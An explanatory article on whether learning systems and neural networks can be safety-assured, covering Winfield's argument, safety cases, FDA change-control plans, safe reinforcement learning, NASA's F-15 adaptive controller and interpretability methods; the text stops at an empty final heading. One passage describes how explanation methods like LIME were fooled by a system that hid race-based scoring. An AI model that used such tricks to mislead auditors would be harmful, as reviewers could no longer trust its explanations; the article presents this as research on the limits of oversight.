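# Can the safety of autonomous systems that learn be assured when neural networks are black boxes?

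## What is the argument that safety assurance of learning systems is hard but not intractable?

Safety assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers do this for safety-critical systems, such as aircraft autopilots and train brakes, whose failure could seriously injure or kill people. Their methods were developed for machines with fixed behaviour and a design that a reviewer can read, but a machine that learns from data may have neither.

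Between 2016 and 2018, the roboticist Alan Winfield, of the University of the West of England, argued that engineers may yet find ways to assure systems that learn, despite this mismatch. He was less optimistic about neural networks, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, because it may remain impossible to inspect their inner workings. He proposed building safety-critical machines from other kinds of AI instead, which would slow the field down.

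### What assurance involves

Safety engineers mostly agree on what *assurance* means. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) defines it as justified confidence that a system has the dependability attributes that apply to it, such as reliability. The word "acceptably" in the definition above also matters, because no machine is perfectly safe and nobody tries to show that one is.

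In a talk on safety engineering, Dietterich (2025) lists the usual steps for assuring the safety of a conventional machine. Engineers first define the operating domain, which is the set of conditions the machine will work in. They go through scenarios to identify what harm could follow and how severe and likely it would be, and they determine how much risk society will accept. Then they break the design and its requirements into parts, add protections such as a duplicate subsystem, and develop tests and formal checks. Verification checks that the system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that those requirements were the right ones for the job.

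Take an emergency brake for a car that will drive on dry or wet roads, above freezing, at up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its engineers might write a single rule: brake when the distance to a stationary obstacle falls to

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes bite and a the deceleration they deliver. If t is 0.5 seconds and the brakes manage at least 5 m/s² on a wet road, a car at 20 m/s must start braking 10 + 40 = 50 metres out. Verification would show that the software computes this formula correctly and never commands the brakes later. Validation would ask whether the rule itself will do, for example when a child steps out 30 metres ahead.

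Engineers gather the results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) describes two kinds of argument that a British defence standard expected in a safety case, both of which are needed for software that lives depend on. Engineers base the first kind on how the software behaved in tests, and the second, called analytical, on a study of the design that works out what the software will do and shows that it deals with every listed hazard.

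Certification is the last step, in which an authority examines the case and formally accepts that the system meets the rules for its use. Winfield and Jirotka (2018) point out in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* that the law may require safety-critical systems to conform to a published standard before they are certified. They credit the safety of commercial aircraft to this process, good design, and the public investigation of accidents.

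### How engineers train and use a neural network

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple numerical units. Each unit takes some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes on

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

if z is positive and zero if it is not. (Other output rules exist, but this one is common.) The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The designer chooses the number of layers and units. Nobody chooses the weights by hand.

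Suppose the car needs a network that takes a camera image and returns the distance to the nearest obstacle. The weights begin as random numbers. The developers feed in an image for which they know the true distance, say 42 metres, and the network returns 60. They score the error, often by squaring it, which gives 18² = 324. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates how much the score would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the score. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the score and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over a large collection of images until the errors are small enough on images the network has not trained on.

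In use, the same arithmetic turns an image into a distance without the correction step. A system is frozen if its weights no longer change after release, and learning in service if the correction step keeps running on the road.

A reviewer cannot point to a line in such a network that contains the rule for pedestrians. The developers supplied examples and an error score, and the training program found weights that fit them. Kurd and Kelly complained that a typical network's behaviour is spread across its weights in a way nobody can comprehend. This removes most of the material for an analytical argument, so engineers have to rely on tests.

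### Winfield's argument

Winfield made this argument in May 2016 in *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, his written evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into robotics and AI. He observed that existing critical software contains no AI because people generally regard AI systems, especially machine learning, as impossible to verify for safety-critical uses. He gave the committee two reasons for this view.

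The first difficulty is that verification methods typically assume the system's behaviour will never change. A system that learns does change its behaviour, so the earlier verification no longer holds. The braking rule shows how this can happen even in a simple machine. Suppose the car re-estimates its own deceleration, a, from each stop it makes. A month of dry weather pushes the estimate up to 8 m/s², so the car now starts braking at 10 + 25 = 35 metres. On the next wet road the brakes deliver only 5 m/s² again, and the car needs 50 metres to stop. The software still computes the formula correctly, but the value of a is no longer the one the verification relied on.

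The second reason is that it is hard to tell from a trained network's internals why it gives a particular output, which is known as the black box problem. Winfield went further and called this impossible. He was partly worried about accidents. If an AI makes a disastrously wrong decision, investigators need to follow the logic that led to it, and they cannot read that logic in a neural network.

He told the committee that verifying and validating systems that learn was a subject of current research and might not be intractable. The black box problem might be intractable for neural networks, he said, but developers could avoid it by using "algorithmic approaches to AI", by which he meant AI without neural networks.

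Winfield (2017) repeated the argument for general readers in *Part 1* of a blog series on what he called the infrastructure of life. He added that following his advice would mean slower, more cautious and incremental development of autonomous systems, and almost certainly regulation. One example was a law against running a driverless car without a certified autopilot, under standards that did not exist at the time. He expected resistance because there was commercial and political pressure against such changes and no country wanted to fall behind. The 2016 evidence and the 2018 paper also discuss regulation, but neither presents slower progress as a drawback of following the advice.

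The post doesn't make clear which choice requires this sacrifice. Waiting for research on the verification of learning systems takes time. Giving up neural networks means losing capability, which Winfield only hints at by quoting a line from Luke Muehlhauser's essay on transparency. Someone could accept the delay and still refuse to give up neural networks.

The strength of the claim also varies between versions. The post states flatly that safety assurance of systems that learn is "hard but not intractable". The earlier evidence and the later paper have "may not be intractable", which expresses a hope supported by research. They also refer to verification and validation, which are narrower than the post's assurance and certification. By 2018 the obstacles were stated less strongly too. Learning was only *likely* to invalidate an earlier verification, and examining a network's internals was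 "more or less impossible" rather than impossible. Winfield and Jirotka still recommended avoiding neural networks, and cited in support an AI Now Institute report that urged core public agencies to stop using black-box systems.

Winfield was blunter in his evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2017). He described AI systems as engineered products, like washing machines, and said driverless-car autopilots and medical-diagnosis systems should meet the standard of provable safety that people expect of aircraft autopilots. He also said it should always be possible to find out why an AI made a particular decision. He accepted that this means "we should not be using systems that are not transparent", and gave deep learning (training networks with many layers) as an example.

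### Two obstacles, four kinds of system

The two obstacles are separate, though they often occur together because the best-known learning systems are neural networks. A system may be frozen or still learning, and it may be readable or opaque, which gives four combinations. The car's brake and camera can provide examples of all four.

| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen** | The braking rule with a fixed at 5 m/s²; a conventional aircraft autopilot | The camera network with its weights locked before release |
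| **Still learning in service** | The braking rule when it re-estimates a after every stop | The camera network when it goes on adjusting its weights on the road |

Traditional certification suits systems in the top left. The learning brake at bottom left can go wrong, as the wet road showed, but an engineer can see what it has learned, because it is a single number with a known meaning. She can also cap the estimate at 5 m/s². Learning can then only make the car brake earlier, sometimes needlessly, and the original verification still covers every state the system can reach. So learning does not invalidate the earlier approval in every case, and the 2018 paper's "likely to be rendered invalid" is more accurate than the two earlier texts' "is rendered invalid".

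A reader of the 2017 post objected that an aircraft's AI doesn't have to learn in flight. Developers, he said, can train it, freeze the result, test it and release it, then use data from the field in a new round of training that goes through the same tests. Winfield agreed that training the network offline "solves the learning problem", but replied that it doesn't solve the black box problem. His concession limits the learning problem to systems that must learn in service. For a frozen network, only opacity remains, and Winfield's only remedy for that is to use something other than a neural network.

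In the same exchange, Winfield and the reader disagreed about evidence. The reader thought a car that braked unconventionally and stopped in half the distance was plainly a good thing. Winfield said he would be very worried by such a car if nobody understood why it braked that way. An engineer who has watched a thousand of these stops knows how the car behaved each time. With an explanation, she could also infer something about how it would behave on roads she has not tried.

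A neural network is not necessarily opaque. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, Kurd and Kelly (2007) described a constrained type of neural network whose behaviour engineers can state in meaningful expressions. They claimed that it supports analytical arguments for certification while keeping valuable performance. In *Safety-Critical Software and Safety-Critical Artificial Intelligence*, Douthwaite and Kelly (2018) looked at Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of named variables linked by probabilities, not neural networks. These also raise assurance concerns that conventional software does not, in part because developers often build them from large amounts of operational data. Avoiding neural networks may therefore remove the opacity but leave the safety engineer with other problems that come from learning from data.

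### Three meanings of "intractable"

Winfield never defines the word on which his conclusion turns. It has at least three meanings, and they call for different responses.

Some problems are *impossible in principle*, meaning that no method could solve them, however much time, computing power or research was available. The standard example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

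A problem can have a solution but require *too much computation*, because the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could finish it. Checking a frozen camera network by brute force is an example. A digital image has a finite number of possible values, so in principle someone could feed the network every possible image and check every answer. But for a greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, there are 256 to the power 10,000 possible images, or roughly a 1 followed by 24,082 zeros. That rules out brute force, but a method that checks many images at once may still be feasible.

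A problem can also *lack any accepted method*, either because nobody has found a technique or because the authorities do not yet trust the existing techniques enough to grant a certificate. This describes the state of a field at a given time, which can change through research or when a committee agrees on a standard.

Winfield's answer on systems that learn makes most sense as a claim that engineers do not yet have a method for assuring their safety. He offers research in progress as grounds for optimism, though he complains in a footnote to the post that there is "nowhere near enough" of it. His language about the black box sounds more like a claim that assurance is impossible in principle, but none of the three texts contains a proof of this, or even an estimate of how much work it would take to trace a network's decision. They support only the claim that in 2016 nobody could do so to an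 engineer's satisfaction.

The problem Winfield describes also differs from the one a certifier has to solve. He asks why a network made a decision. The exhaustive check of the camera, if anyone could run it, would establish that the network never returns a dangerously wrong distance for any image on which the true distance is known, but it wouldn't explain why the network returns the distances it does. An explanation is one route to assurance and a great help after an accident, but Winfield assumes without argument that assurance always requires one.

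### Other safety engineers on neural networks

Hessami and Sutherland (2019) reported a harsher verdict than Winfield's. In *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, they wrote that proving such systems acceptably safe was "considered impossible in the current state of the art", for two reasons. First, the units in a network have so many connections that a network could take many alternative decisions in parallel, many of them difficult or impossible to verify. Second, the software tools developers use to build networks, such as Google's TensorFlow, were not qualified for safety work.

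Their "impossible" described the situation at the time of writing, and they went on to propose solutions. One was to isolate and segregate a network's functions so that engineers could begin to demonstrate safety. Another was to have differently trained networks compete, describe the contest with game theory, and use a search tree to reach a result that someone could verify. At the same symposium in Bristol, Allsopp, Smith and colleagues (2019) were working on the safety argument itself in *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*, which suggests they thought such an argument was possible. The field lacked an accepted method in 2019.

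Kurd and Kelly had reached a more hopeful position sixteen years earlier, from an equally bleak starting point. They found a "complete absence of analytical certification methods" for neural networks and noted that industry typically confined them to advisory roles, with no final say. Their response was to write down what a safety case for a network would have to show. Under the top-level claim that the network is acceptably safe for a specified function, Kurd and Kelly placed four criteria:

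- The network performs the function that its designers wanted, or a part of that function for which they have found and dealt with all the hazards.
- Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable. Learning something new must not spoil an answer that used to be right.
- It tolerates faults in its inputs, for instance by detecting and suppressing data from outside the range it was meant for. They treated this criterion as optional, depending on the application.
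- It does not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the input. A monitor or a fixed bound on the output might secure this.

The second criterion addresses what Winfield would later call the problem of systems that learn. It allows learning but limits what learning may change, much as the cap on the brake's estimate does. For the first criterion, they wanted analysis of the network's internal structure and said that studying inputs and outputs alone would not be enough. They were about as demanding as Winfield on opacity, but he would leave neural networks out of safety-critical machines, while they would reshape the networks until an engineer could argue for their safety.

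The 2003 paper does not show that this works. It contains no completed safety case and leaves the detailed supporting arguments to later research. One constraint it gives as an example is to permit learning during development and forbid it once the network is in use, which protects the safety argument from later changes. Kurd and Kelly warned that restrictions of this sort could go too far and take away the adaptability that had made neural networks attractive.

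## Can a system that goes on learning in service be assured?

Winfield's first obstacle was that learning invalidates earlier verification. A neural network that processes camera images and keeps learning on the road has different weights a week after its approval. Nobody has collected evidence about how it behaves with the new weights, so it is hard to say what the approval covers.

The problem grows with the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars that leave the factory with identical software and learn from their own journeys become ten thousand different systems, none of them the one the authority examined. What each car learns depends on weather and traffic the manufacturer doesn't control. Engineers in civil aviation carry out safety analyses whenever anyone changes the system, as Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, but no team could do that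 for a network that adjusts itself many times a second.

An approval that remains valid as the system learns therefore has to cover more than a single fixed function. It could cover a procedure for making changes, or every state the system can reach by learning, as the cap on the braking estimate made possible.

### Freezing the model and releasing it again

Most developers of products described as learning avoid the question by freezing each version before release and training its successor offline, an approach Winfield accepted. Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on frozen models. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration separates "learned" AI, trained before deployment, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation and needs extra oversight.

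A network whose weights are frozen can still get worse as the world around it changes. Engineers call it data drift when the inputs change, for example when electric scooters that were absent from the training images appear on the streets. Concept drift means that the right answer for a given input has changed, for example when a city repaints its bus lanes and a red surface no longer means what it did.

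The developers then have to make a new version and get it approved. If the review takes nine months, people keep using a version with a known fault until it ends. Frequent re-approval is also expensive, which gives a manufacturer a reason to save up improvements or not make them.

### Approving the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, can approve some changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer includes a predetermined change control plan in its application, and the FDA reviews the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

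FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts for a plan covering an AI device:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* explains how it will develop, validate and release them, including how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and issue updates.
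- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA first described the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave it a statutory basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's current guidance is the August 2025 edition of *Marketing Submission Recommendations*. It is not binding, so a manufacturer can satisfy the law in another way. It applies to all three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale, De Novo classification for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points out that some modifications still require a new submission.

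A plan can't authorise unlimited changes. The FDA has also drafted guidance on such plans for medical devices in general. The law firm King & Spalding quotes its view that a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". The plan becomes part of the device's authorisation, and the standards for when a change needs a new submission stay the same.

This partly answers Winfield. The approval covers the current device and a limited set of later versions, each of which has to pass tests that the regulator has already seen. But it only works for changes that someone foresaw. It also suits a model that the manufacturer retrains every few months much better than a device that learns from each patient, because somebody has to validate each change.

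It is harder to tell how much manufacturers use these plans. The FDA reported in 2024 that interest in them had been strong since the 2019 paper and that it was receiving more and more applications for AI devices, but neither statement gives the number of manufacturers that have changed a device under a plan.

### A change plan for an image classifier

Suppose a company sells software that classifies photographs of skin lesions as "refer to a specialist" or "no referral". The authorised version works with four phone cameras and catches 94% of melanomas in a test set. The company wants to retrain the network to work with a fifth camera too. A plan could look like the one below, which uses invented figures.

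| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| What may change | The network's weights, through retraining on new labelled images, and the addition of the fifth camera |
| What may not change | The two possible outputs, the restriction to adult patients, the network's layout |
| Acceptance test | 1,000 melanomas and 4,000 harmless lesions that the developers never train on |
| Conditions for release | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for melanomas caught is at least 92%; the new version catches at least 90% on every camera; it misses no more than 10 melanomas that the current version catches; it correctly clears at least 80% of harmless lesions |
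| First release | 5% of clinics for four weeks |
| Rollback trigger | The share of images marked "refer" leaves the range 20–30% over any 1,000 consecutive images, or specialists confirm more missed melanomas than the plan allows |

The first retrained version catches 950 of the 1,000 melanomas, with a confidence interval of roughly 93.5% to 96.5%, so it passes the overall test. It misses 8 melanomas that the old version caught and catches 18 that the old version missed, which is also within the rules. But it catches only 178 of the 200 test melanomas from the fifth camera, or 89%, so the company can't release it.

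The developers collect more images from that camera and train again. The second version catches 186 of the 200, meets the other conditions and goes out to the first clinics. (With 200 cases, the true rate could still be slightly below 90%. How many cases an update needs is a separate statistical question.)

Biopsy results take weeks, so the rollback trigger has to rely on the share of images the software refers. If that share is normally 25%, chance alone moves it by about 1.4 percentage points in a batch of 1,000. A jump to 31% probably means something has changed, and the company restores the old version while it investigates. The trigger would not catch a fault that makes the software refer the wrong patients but leaves the share at 25%, so the plan also counts confirmed misses.

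Extending the software to children would fall outside this plan. The company would have to go back to the FDA.

### Checking every version

The same gates can work without advance approval from a regulator. A developer tests every candidate against fixed requirements, releases it to a few users and keeps the previous version ready. The condition about melanomas that the old version caught is important because training on new examples can make a network worse at what it already does well. Kurd and Kelly also asked for protection against this.

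Testing every update gives unsafe versions more chances to pass than a single approval does. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe version 5% of the time. If developers submit 20 unsafe versions over a few years and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reusing the same test images makes this worse, because developers learn from each failure how to pass on those particular images. A careful plan would therefore include new test cases and limit the number of attempts.

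Rollback restores the old weights but doesn't undo harm, and it takes time. A clinic can go back to last month's software overnight, but an aircraft adapting to a damaged tail needs its new behaviour within seconds, before anyone can examine it. In that case, the assurance has to come from the learning algorithm and the limits placed on it.

### Learning that stays within a limit

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. This is dangerous in service because trying actions includes trying bad ones. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost for unsafe events and a limit on it:

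maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ the cost, d the permitted total cost and E the average over many runs. A car might earn reward for short journey times and incur a cost of 1 each time it comes within a metre of an obstacle.

The limit applies to an average, so a car can stay within it overall while nearly all its close calls happen on wet roads at night. Guarantees about each learning step are approximate. Constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm from 2017, restricts how far each update can change the system's behaviour, because it uses data gathered under the old behaviour to estimate whether the new behaviour will stay within the limit. In theory, this bounds how far an update can exceed the limit, but an update can still exceed it.

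Safe exploration methods are stricter and are meant to keep every trial within the limit. They start from a setting known to be safe and move only as far as the evidence permits. For example, at 20 m/s the car starts braking at 10 + 200/â metres, where â is the deceleration it assumes. The approved value is 5 m/s², so it starts braking at 50 metres. On a dry road the brakes achieve 8 m/s², and the car stops with 15 metres to spare. Its engineers want it to brake later but always stop with at least 3 metres to spare.

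They can work out that for values of â above 5, each increase of 1 m/s² shortens that gap by at most 8 metres. The gap is 12 metres longer than required, so the car can safely raise â by 12/8 = 1.5, to 6.5. It tries this and stops with 5.8 metres left, which is 2.8 metres more than required and permits a further increase of about 0.35. The steps keep shrinking and â approaches 7.1, where the gap is exactly 3 metres, without the car ever breaking the limit.

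Rain then brings back the earlier wet-road problem, because the car starts braking at 38 metres but needs 50. The calculation was correct, but it assumed that the road would stay as it was during the trials. Real methods replace the exact measurements with statistical estimates so that they can handle noise, but they still need a safe starting point and a correct bound on how quickly the outcome can change. If the engineers had set that bound at 4 metres instead of 8, the first step would have taken â to 8, and the car would have stopped with no gap.

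The engineers must also be able to write the limit down. Goodloe calls a requirement precise enough to build and test against an "actionable specification". Examples are a minimum gap of 3 metres and an instruction to stay inside a marked area of airspace. Nobody has a comparable specification for recognising a pedestrian, or for recognising the birds and cats in Goodloe's examples. A learning algorithm can keep a car's distance within bounds while the car's camera network learns to miss pedestrians.

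### NASA's F-15

A decade before Winfield wrote, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project used a heavily modified F-15 to test whether a neural network that learned in flight could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. The network worked alongside a conventional controller. When the aircraft didn't respond as a reference model predicted, the network learned a correction and added it to the commands.

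It was tiny by today's standards. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe three simplified networks for pitch, roll and yaw, with 23 weights between them. Each output was a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. Eighty times a second, the system changed its weights by

ΔW = −G(U·B + L·|U|·W)·Δt

where U is the error, B the inputs, G the speed of learning and Δt the time step. The term with L pulls the weights back towards zero so that they don't grow without limit. The engineers also capped the weights and added dead zones, which made the network ignore errors below a threshold. They set the thresholds at 120% of the errors they saw in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft.

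*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team checked the system. A mathematical proof showed that the weights and the tracking error would stay bounded. Such proofs define a quantity that behaves somewhat like energy and show that it must fall whenever the errors or weights become too large. The team also wrote absolute requirements and ran scripted simulations for each one, and the test conductor and a witness marked each result pass or fail. Pilots then flew the system in a simulator.

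The engineers were most worried that the network would suddenly command a control surface to move as far as it could. They simulated this fault at half-second intervals through each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 runs. Their first safety monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but in one run the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g, which was unacceptable. They added a second monitor that limited how long the network's command could keep moving quickly in one direction, and the peak fell to about 2.3 g. When a command reached that limit, the monitor stopped the network's learning. If the command stayed at the limit, the aircraft went back to its conventional controls.

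In flights in early 2006, the team simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. The pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement from the network. Pitch control generally improved, but one pilot's own corrections fed a roll oscillation, and he rated the handling 7 in two of his three tests.

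The cause was partly a weight that fed roll commands into pitch. Another weight could have compensated, but the dead zone kept the roll errors from reaching the network even during the oscillation, so it learned nothing from them. The engineers had added the dead zone to stop the network from adapting to trivial errors, and it became an example of the excessive restriction that Kurd and Kelly had warned about. The pilots were adapting too. One rated a jammed tail 6 and 5 on two tasks without the network, then 3 and 3 when he tried it again on a later date.

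The network did better when the team made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, which is the extra delay, expressed as an angle, that a control loop can take before it becomes unstable. Under the most severe fault flown both with and without learning, the margin was 46 degrees with it and 17 degrees without. But when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, the network's weights kept changing instead of settling, and one reached its cap. The continued learning brought the aircraft's behaviour closer to its reference model but reduced the stability margin at high frequencies, because the learning rule included no measure of that margin.

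The team then redesigned the network. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues traced much of the trouble to an input calculated from the same error that drove the learning, which made some weights grow quickly in one direction. They removed that input, simplified the dead zones and slowed the learning during large manoeuvres. With a jammed stabilator, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without a network, 5 with the first network and 3 with the redesigned one. They cautioned that a definitive rating would need more data.

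The programme supports Winfield's "not intractable", with some qualifications. NASA put a learning network in a piloted aircraft, kept it within limits and learned from its faults. Bosworth reported in a slide summary that the safety monitors had disengaged the network only after very aggressive pilot inputs. But this was a research aircraft with test pilots and a conventional controller to fall back on, and the oscillation occurred despite the proof that errors were bounded. The engineers could also diagnose the fault by changing one weight at a time in a simple model, because each weight had a known meaning. They could not do this with a camera network with millions of weights. In their conference slides, Burken and colleagues asked "How can we certify a Neural Network?" among other questions, and did not answer all of them.

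### Safety cases that change with the system

A conventional safety case describes a system as it is when engineers finish the argument. If the system or its surroundings keep changing, someone has to keep checking that the argument still holds. In a *dynamic safety case*, engineers update the argument while the system is in use. They link its claims and assumptions to measurements from the field and decide beforehand what to do when a measurement falls outside its allowed range.

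The skin-lesion software could have such a case. The claim that it catches enough melanomas depends on the assumption that nearly all the photographs come from camera software the company has tested. Suppose the company checks the software version in each image file and requires at least 98% of the photographs to come from tested versions. In the seventh month, a phone manufacturer changes how its camera sharpens pictures, and the share drops to 91%. The claim has now lost part of its support, even though the network hasn't changed and nobody has reported a missed cancer. Going back to the previous network wouldn't help, because the company hasn't tested it on the new pictures either. The planned response might be to refuse images from the new camera software until the company has tested them.

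This reveals the gap between evidence and use much sooner than a yearly review would, but only for assumptions that somebody wrote down and found a way to measure. If the company decides for itself when a claim has lost too much support, it has a commercial reason to decide late. A regulator could agree thresholds with the company in advance, much as the FDA does with change plans, and require a report whenever the system crosses one.

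Aviation does not yet have an established way to assure a system that goes on learning in service. The study from the Witwatersrand combined a review of standards with expert interviews and found gaps in assurance after deployment, where practical guidance is vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. It cites an earlier review of 329 publications on AI safety assurance across several industries, which also found no unified framework for the whole life of a system. The study's proposed framework, which is still conceptual, would add drift detection and oversight of retraining to existing certification processes and continue verification after the aircraft enters service.

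## In what sense is a neural network a black box, and how far can it be opened?

Freezing a network before release stops it from learning in service, but it doesn't remove the opacity that worried Winfield more. Suppose the camera network returned 60 metres for an obstacle 42 metres away, and the car hit it. An investigator would have every weight, and could feed in the same image, get 60 again, and write down each multiplication along the way. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in evidence to the Canadian parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca, that nothing in such a system was hidden, and called it "a complex box".

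An investigator could have a complete list of the network's multiplications and still not know what went wrong, because nobody gave the weights a meaning and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The engineer Philip Koopman told IEEE Spectrum, in *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, that there are only statistical numbers inside such a model. A car trained to avoid pedestrians using test staff in orange safety shirts may have learned to recognise either arms and legs or orange shirts.

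Dean Pomerleau met this problem in the early 1990s, when a small network he had trained to steer a van failed as the van approached a bridge. According to Scientific American, he found the cause by testing the software's responses to many different images. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to find the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass. So an engineer can sometimes discover why a network fails without reading its weights, though in this case he investigated only after the failure.

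The word "opaque" covers several problems. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because a person lacks the training or time to follow all the connections, from systems that are opaque in principle, because nobody could understand them. They think almost all systems trained on large datasets are both. But their grounds for opacity in principle include a lack of mathematics that research could supply, so it is more like a gap in current methods than a permanent limit.

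In 2017 Winfield himself told Scientific American only that it was "very difficult" to find out why a network made a decision. His example was a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which he said nobody could yet explain. Some researchers have since tried to explain such decisions by studying how a network's output responds to its input, and others by trying to work out what the numbers inside it do.

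### Saliency maps and surrogate models

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected the output. The simplest kind calculates, for each pixel xᵢ, how much the output y would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

sᵢ = |∂y/∂xᵢ|

The program then colours the pixels with the largest values. If the map for the camera network highlights a shadow beside the obstacle, the investigator has a lead, because she knows the network was sensitive to that area, though not what it did with the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the same distinction and adds that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

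Bengio told the parliamentarians that it was very easy to find out which inputs mattered most to a decision. Two tests suggest that getting a correct answer is harder than getting an answer. In one, from 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The network could no longer recognise anything, so a good explanation should have changed completely. With some methods, the map of which parts of a picture mattered hardly changed, so an engineer would have found it just as convincing for a network that had learned nothing. Those methods were mostly tracing the edges of objects in the picture.

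The other test changes the input in a way that makes no difference to the result. For example, suppose a network computes y = 3x₁ + x₂ from the brightness of two pixels. If the values are 0.2 and 0.9, the output is 1.5. One common way of assigning credit multiplies each input by its weight, which gives the first pixel 0.6 and the second 0.9, so the second looks more important. If a new camera adds 1 to every brightness value and the developers subtract 4 at the end to compensate, the output is still 3.6 + 1.9 − 4 = 1.5, and it stays the same for every other image too. But the credit is now 3.6 and 1.9, so the first pixel looks more important. The simple map above passes this test, because its values are 3 and 1 both times. Barez and colleagues cite both tests as reasons for caution, and they recommend these methods for triage and debugging but not where someone needs to know how the network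 computed its answer.

A local surrogate model is a simple formula that imitates a network near one input. The best-known method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs them through the network and fits a weighted sum to the results. For a photograph of a skin lesion, it might blank out different patches and show that the ruler a doctor had placed next to the lesion contributed most to the network's output, "refer to a specialist".

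The formula holds only near the input it came from. The braking rule shows how quickly it can go wrong. At 20 m/s, with a fixed at 5, the rule gives 50 metres, and each extra metre per second adds about 4.5 metres. A surrogate built there would be

d ≈ 50 + 4.5(v − 20)

At 19 m/s the surrogate gives a stopping distance of 45.5 metres, close to the true figure of 45.6. At 10 m/s it gives 5 metres, but the car needs 15. Someone who assumed the surrogate described the whole system would therefore approve a car that can't stop in time at low speed.

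A developer can also deceive the method, as Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) with a program that scored people by race. The altered copies that LIME makes rarely look like real records, so the researchers trained a second program to spot them and had the system score those copies by an irrelevant column. LIME then tended to identify that column as the basis for the scores, while the system still scored real people by race. A regulator who relied on such explanations would have to trust the manufacturer not to manipulate them.

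### Features and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm a network has learned. They look first for *features*, which are patterns in the network's internal numbers that stand for something a person can name, such as a wheel or a French word. A feature rarely corresponds to a single unit, because a network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units.

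To separate them, researchers often train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a layer's internal values, a, as a sum of fixed patterns:

a ≈ u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + uₙdₙ

There may be thousands of patterns d, but the training forces nearly all the amounts u to be zero for any one input. Researchers then look at the inputs that make a given u large and label the pattern. A *circuit* is a group of features or units, with the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. To check one, researchers switch parts of it off, or set them to the values they would have for another input. They then see whether the output changes as their account predicts, a test that air accident investigators cannot run on a pilot.

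The method has worked well on very small networks, although progress has been slower than the first results suggested. One test case is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published an account of how a one-layer network does it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this account described the inputs and outputs of one kind of layer, but not how the layer turned one into the other. The later paper explains that the layer approximates an integral, much as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin slices.

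Three teams have in turn explained a related family of networks, trained on the multiplication tables of groups (a generalisation of this arithmetic). Barez and colleagues recount that the second team found the first explanation incomplete and offered another, and that the third found both incomplete and proposed a broader one that covered them. Each team had examined the weights and run careful experiments. An engineer who had put the first explanation into a safety case would have had to withdraw part of it, even though the network was small enough to study exhaustively.

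### Tracing a decision in a language model

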